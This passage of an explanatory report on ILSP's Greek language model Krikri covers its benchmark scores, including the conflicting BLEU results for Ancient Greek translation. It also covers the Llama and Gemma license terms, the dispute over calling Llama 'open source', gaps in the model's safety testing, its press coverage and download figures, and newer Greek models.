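| History | 63.3 | – | 69.0 | 44.4 | 66.2 |
| Ancient Greek | 51.1 | 21.0 | 57.1 | 35.3 | 65.5 |
| Latin | 73.3 | 12.3 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 64.0 |
| Economics | 54.8 | – | 56.7 | 24.3 | 76.8 |
| Computer science | 56.7 | 7.5 | 71.4 | 41.4 | 77.9 |
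| Biology | 51.4 | 20.5 | 63.4 | 30.3 | 69.8 |
| Chemistry | 48.1 | – | 55.3 | 23.2 | 84.5 |
| Physics | 48.7 | – | 51.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |
| Mathematics | 54.8 | – | 61.5 | 19.5 | 91.6 |
| All | 56.7 | 15.6 | 59.3 | 30.8 | 74.0 |

Krikri matches the larger Gemma 4 in Greek language and is slightly ahead in history, but is far behind in mathematics and chemistry. It scored 96.7% on closed language questions, the best of the four models tested. However, the percentages suggest there were only about 30 such questions, which would make its lead over Gemma 4 and Qwen3 32B three answers.

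Krikri's advantage over Llama 3.1 is 28.5 points on open questions but only 7.3 on closed ones, and Llama was ahead on closed mathematics questions, 61.3 to 54.8. Krikri's Greek is better, which should help most when the model has to write. But the judge model may have widened the gap. Gemma 3 27B graded the open answers, and Krikri had learned from answers by Gemma 2 27B, the judge's predecessor, so the judge may favor Krikri's style. Kyriazi and colleagues also found the judge too lenient, sometimes giving a quarter of the marks for a wrong answer that showed effort.

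The school exams gave a similar picture. Krikri scored 47.1% on closed questions, 21.7% on short ones and 69.9% on open ones, against 43.9%, 7.1% and 45.5% for Llama. In open questions on Greek language it was narrowly ahead of Gemma 4, with 77.5% to 75.9%, while in open mathematics questions it trailed by 20 points. (The physics score rests on just nine questions.)

Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised Krikri's score on closed university questions to 65.3% but cut its score on short ones from 15.6% to 4.9%. Kyriazi and colleagues think the examples overloaded the context window, but they did not test whether the format caused the drop instead. The format seems the more likely cause, because five examples should take up only a small part of the 128,000-token window.

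### Two very different scores for Ancient Greek

ILSP researchers have published two BLEU scores for Krikri Instruct's translation from Ancient into Modern Greek that are hard to reconcile. Roussis and colleagues report 54.66, while Mavromatis, Sofianopoulos and colleagues report 8.29 in *Ancient Greek to Modern Greek Machine Translation* (May 2026).

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one, the reference:

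BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighboring words, and so on up to sequences of four words. B lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference. A correct translation can score badly because the human translator chose different words.

The higher score comes from 100 hand-translated sentences. The lower one comes from 2,000 passages, mostly single sentences, from literary, historical and biblical texts with published translations, which are often fairly free. Mavromatis and colleagues then trained Krikri on 128,231 more pairs of this kind, but it still scored only 13.16. COMET, a measure trained to predict human ratings, rose only from 0.695 to 0.702. That much training should have helped more if Krikri had simply been bad at Ancient Greek, so the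 low score is probably due largely to the free translations.

Other explanations are weaker:

- About 5% of the pairs are mismatched, which is far too few to account for a gap of 46 points.
- Rare dialects aren't the cause, since the 2,000 pairs are all in Attic or the later common Greek called Koine. On 250 pairs in Ionic, Doric and Homeric Greek, the score before training was only a little lower, at 6.55.

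The reason for the high score on the 100 sentences is less clear. The sentences may be easy, their translations may be literal, or Krikri may have seen some of them in training. Neither score shows how reliable a translation will be, and Mavromatis and colleagues call for human evaluation. Translating into Ancient Greek is harder, and Krikri scored 20.41 on the same 100 sentences.

### Newer models

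When Krikri came out in February 2025, its Greek training gave it a clear advantage over most models of its size. General models have since caught up in factual knowledge. In the GreekMMLU results of February 2026, the base model of Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released a few months after Krikri, scores 68.8 without examples in the prompt, while Krikri's base model scores 63.3. With five examples, the gap narrows to 72.8 against 70.9, but Krikri leads on the specifically Greek subjects, 80.2 to 75.9.

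Larger open-weight models score well above Krikri. When Perros and colleagues ran GreekMMLU without examples in July 2026, Gemma 4 31B scored 81.8, Qwen3.6-27B 79.5 and Krikri Instruct 67.3. The two larger models need several times as much memory as Krikri. Among the commercial models Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 scored 87.8 without examples and Gemini 3 Flash 93.2, and neither is specific to Greek.

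## What does the license allow, what is known about safety, and how was the model received?

Greek companies and universities may use and adapt Krikri for free and sell what they build with it, as long as they follow Meta's license conditions. Much less is known about the model's safety or how many people use it.

### What the license permits and requires

ILSP released Krikri under the Llama 3.1 Community License. Meta wrote the license for the original model, *Llama 3.1 8B*, whose download page has the full text. The license lets people use, copy, change and redistribute the model anywhere in the world without paying. As far as Meta is concerned, they own the changes they make and don't have to publish them.

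Most of the conditions apply only to those who pass the model on or offer a product that contains it. A university that fine-tunes Krikri for its own research must obey the law and Meta's acceptable use policy, but it can call the model whatever it likes. If it publishes the model, it must also:

- include a copy of the license and a text file with Meta's copyright notice
- display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example on a website or in the documentation
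- begin the model's name with "Llama"

The naming rule also covers published models trained on Llama's output. Meta's previous license, for Llama 3, banned using output to improve any other large language model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows that Meta dropped this ban.

The acceptable use policy forbids crime, harassment, fraud and malware. It also forbids military uses, the operation of critical infrastructure, and the unlicensed practice of professions such as law and medicine. ILSP advertises Krikri's knowledge of both fields, so the last restriction matters to any firm that wants to build a legal or medical assistant.

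A company needs separate permission from Meta, which Meta can refuse, if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. No purely Greek firm comes near that number, but the requirement might apply to the Greek subsidiary of a very large technology company.

Suppose a firm in Thessaloniki fine-tunes Krikri on old customer emails and sells hotels a chatbot that answers guests' questions:

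1. The firm pays no license fee and can charge the hotels what it likes.
2. It puts "Built with Llama" on its website or in the chat window. It must do this even if the chatbot runs on its own servers, because the rule covers services as well as copies.
3. It names the fine-tuned model something like Llama-Xenia-8B. The rule concerns the model, so the firm can still sell the product as Xenia. The license doesn't define "made available", which leaves some doubt about models that customers reach only through a chat window, but following the rule costs little.
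4. If a hotel wants to run the chatbot on its own computers, the firm supplies the license and the notice file along with the weights.
5. It doesn't pass the chatbot off as a human receptionist, and it warns guests that answers may be wrong. The use policy requires firms to disclose known dangers, and Krikri's developers have themselves written that it tends to make things up.

The firm also takes on some legal risk. Meta gives no warranty, and the firm must cover Meta's costs if a third party sues Meta over the firm's use of the model. The firm's contract is with Meta's Irish subsidiary, but California law applies and California courts hear any dispute. The firm loses its license the day it sues anyone on the claim that Llama or its output infringes the firm's own rights. A Greek publisher that ran its help desk on Krikri, for example, would have to stop using the model if it brought such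 a case over its books.

### How Meltemi's license differs

ILSP's earlier model, Meltemi, has far fewer license restrictions than Krikri. Athena Research Center released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that Mistral AI had also used for Meltemi's base model.

| | Krikri (Llama 3.1 license) | Meltemi (Apache 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes, but the largest companies need permission | Yes |
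| Forbidden uses | Those in Meta's use policy | None beyond the law |
| Notices when passing it on | License, notice file, "Built with Llama" | License, existing notices, a note of changed files |
| Name of an adapted model | Must begin with "Llama" | Free choice |
| Effect of suing over infringement | Ends the whole license | Ends only the patent license, in patent cases |

By changing the base model, ILSP therefore gave users a much better model on stricter terms. For the hotel chatbot, the extra conditions are worth accepting because Meltemi scores far lower in the tests. A firm whose intended use Meta prohibits would have to choose Meltemi or another model.

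### The dispute over "open source"

Athena Research Center called Llama 3.1 "open-source" in its notice about the *Kathimerini* article. Meta used the same term, but two organizations that have long defined such software terms object to that description.

The Open Source Initiative maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria for software licenses. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argues that the Llama 3 licenses fail two of them, which forbid discriminating against persons or groups and restricting fields of endeavor. The user threshold and the use policy are the obvious problems. In an earlier statement on Llama 2, the initiative accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

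The Free Software Foundation campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software. About two weeks before Krikri came out, it said of the Llama 3.1 license that "you should not use it, nor any software released under it", according to Slashdot's *FSF* (2025). Taken literally, that advice covers Krikri too. Many of the uses Meta bans in the license are harmful, but the foundation's main argument is that the power to ban them belongs to elected lawmakers, not a company.

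Meta's best-known reply is that "there is no single open source AI definition", as a spokesperson said in October 2024, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). Meta was responding to the Open Source Initiative's new definition for AI, which requires developers to give details of their training data. The reply is partly reasonable as a response to that definition, because people disagree about how much of an AI model must be public. But it doesn't address the complaint about the license, which is based on the older definition of open source software. Meta later became more careful with the term, and called its Llama 4 models open weight rather than open source, according to an April 2025 Euronews article excerpted on the Open Source Initiative's site.

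Krikri's training data are also a problem, because little is known about most of them. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, lists no known information about the training data of its base model, Llama 3.1. Meta says only that it used about 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources. ILSP names many of the sources for the 110 billion tokens it added, but these make up less than 1% of Krikri's pretraining text.

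The Llama 3.1 license does not exclude people in the European Union. The Open Source Initiative's complaint that newer Llama licenses do so could mislead Greek readers, because the exclusion appears in licenses later than 3.1. A commenter on the Initiative's forum quotes the Llama 4 clause, which withholds rights to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies in the EU. That clause doesn't affect Krikri, but it would be an obstacle to building a successor on Llama 4.

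### Gemma's terms

Google's terms may apply as well as Meta's license, because ILSP trained the instruct models partly on answers from Google's Gemma 2 27B. The *Gemma Terms of Use* in force when Krikri came out, dated April 2024, define "Model Derivatives" to include any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's output "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The definition explicitly mentions training on synthetic data generated by Gemma.

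Anyone who distributes such a derivative must give recipients a copy of Google's terms, bind them to Google's use restrictions and include a notice file. Under the terms, the outputs themselves are not derivatives, and Google claims no rights in them. Google kept these provisions when it updated the terms in April 2026, though Gemma 4 has a separate license.

On the page for v1.5, ILSP says it built part of the training data by "distilling" models that perform well in Greek, "such as Gemma 2 27B IT". The page doesn't mention Google's terms or say whether ILSP considers Krikri a Model Derivative. Whether it is one may depend on the phrase about performing "similarly to Gemma". ILSP wanted a good Greek assistant and used Gemma as one of several sources, but it did intend Krikri to learn from Gemma's answers. A company planning to sell a product built on the instruct model could ask ILSP how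 it interprets the clause. A similar question applies to the base model only if Gemma was among the unnamed models that generated its synthetic questions.

### What is known about safety

Roussis and colleagues write in the introduction to their paper that the post-training pipeline "ensures that the model produces helpful, honest, and harmless outputs". That claim is hard to reconcile with their statement near the end that they "have not performed a systematic evaluation against LLM risks". They list discrimination, hate speech, dangerous information and misinformation among the risks they did not test.

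The later statement is more reliable, and "aims to produce" would have been a fairer description than "ensures". ILSP filtered the training data for personal and offensive material, trained the model on safety examples and reviewed answers by hand. These steps probably made harmful answers less common. But without a systematic test, nobody can say how often Krikri still gives them, or whether it refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Greek as in English.

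Krikri did not inherit Meta's safety training, because ILSP started from the base version of Llama 3.1 and Meta trained the instruct version to refuse harmful requests. Greek is also not among the eight languages that Meta supports. Developers may adapt Llama to other languages, but Meta makes them responsible for doing so safely. It "strongly" discourages conversation in an unsupported language without both fine-tuning and additional controls on the system around the model. ILSP has done the fine-tuning, but the controls, such as a filter that checks requests and answers, are up to whoever runs the chatbot. Meta offers filters, but a Greek firm would have to check that they work in Greek.

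The outside tests described in the previous section mostly measured knowledge and language skills. The closest to a safety test was the Greek version of TruthfulQA, on which Krikri's score depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. That is a reason for caution about misinformation, but the test does not cover hate speech or dangerous instructions.

Roussis and colleagues acknowledge invented facts and weaker reasoning. They also acknowledge that gaps in the Greek data may have biased the model's understanding of dialects and specialized fields, including law and medicine, the two fields in which ILSP advertises its expertise. Krikri's modest scores on medical exams support the warning.

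The hotel firm would therefore have to do its own testing before launch. It could send its fine-tuned model a few hundred realistic and hostile requests in Greek and have people read the answers. It should test the final version, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless.

### Press coverage and uptake

Early coverage was friendly and relied heavily on the developers. On 10 February 2025, the day after the launch, *Kathimerini* published an article by Tasoula Karaiskaki that included an interview with the ILSP team. According to Athena's summary, the model strengthens "the digital survival of the Greek language" and spares users the costs and restrictions of commercial models. The model has no usage fees, but Meta's license also imposes restrictions.

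In April, ILSP's director, Vassilis Katsouros, gave an interview to the video channel of the financial newspaper *Naftemporiki*. He stressed that the model is light enough for students and small businesses to use, according to Athena Research Center's *Greek Language Models* (2025). Such interviews show press interest in Krikri, but they are not independent reviews. Researchers who tested the model later assessed it more critically.

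ILSP also tried to interest businesses. More than 70 professionals attended a discussion in Thessaloniki in September 2025, according to Athena Research Center's *LLMs Made in Greece* (2025). Maria Giagkou, a language technology specialist at Athena, spoke about the gap between hype and business reality, and named high costs, the difficulty of adapting models to a language and a lack of training as barriers. Speakers from companies including IBM Research and Gnomon Informatics discussed uses in energy, health and culture. Athena's account mentions no product that runs on Krikri, so the event is better evidence of interest in language models than of demand for Krikri.

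Krikri's use in research is easier to document. Several groups have used it as a baseline for Greek, and researchers, including some at ILSP, have built on it for speech recognition and for translation from Ancient Greek.

The download counts on Hugging Face are low:

- The original instruct model had 512 downloads in the previous month, according to a copy of ILSP's page stored on 17 November 2025. The page still promised test results that ILSP had published by then, so the count may be older than the copy.
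- Version 1.5 had 262 in the previous month, according to a copy stored on 30 August 2026.

These figures are a poor measure of how many people use Krikri. A whole company can use one download, and an automated test may download the same model many times. The counts also leave out ILSP's public chat page and the compressed copies that other people distribute. Because they cover different versions at different times, they don't show whether interest is rising or falling.

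### Greek models in 2026

Krikri now has a larger Greek competitor. On 23 July 2026 the technology company KIEFER announced Sophea-Titan-1, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, according to BusinessNews.gr's *KIEFER* (2026). It handles both text and images, and users can switch between formal and informal Greek. The model is meant for businesses and public bodies that want to keep sensitive data on their own machines, as Naftemporiki's *Tech firm KIEFER launches Greek-language 27-billion-parameter AI model* (2026) also reported.

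BusinessNews.gr credits Meltemi and Llama-Krikri with laying the foundations for open-weight models in Greek. The article gives no test results, so it can't be used to compare the Greek of KIEFER's new model, Sophea-Titan-1, with Krikri's. At full precision, Sophea-Titan-1 would need about 54 gigabytes for its weights, compared with Krikri's 16. KIEFER also offers compressed versions, but Krikri is still easier to run on modest hardware.

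ILSP is working on its own successor to Krikri. In his April 2025 interview, Katsouros described Pharos, a planned Greek center for AI computing, as a springboard for more ambitious models. The center is in Lavrio, southeast of Athens, and its supercomputer, Daedalus, has a capacity of 85.69 petaflops, or about 86 million billion calculations per second. Pharos is meant to provide a basis for Greek language models rather than a finished chatbot, according to E-Radio.gr's *Η ελληνική ΑΙ που φιλοδοξεί να μάθει αργκό* (2026). On 5 November 2026, Euro2day's *Τα 35 χρόνια του ΙΕΛ και η επόμενη ημέρα στην έρευνα* reported that ILSP was preparing a new model under the project. If ILSP again builds on a company's model, that company's license will affect what Greek users can do with the result.
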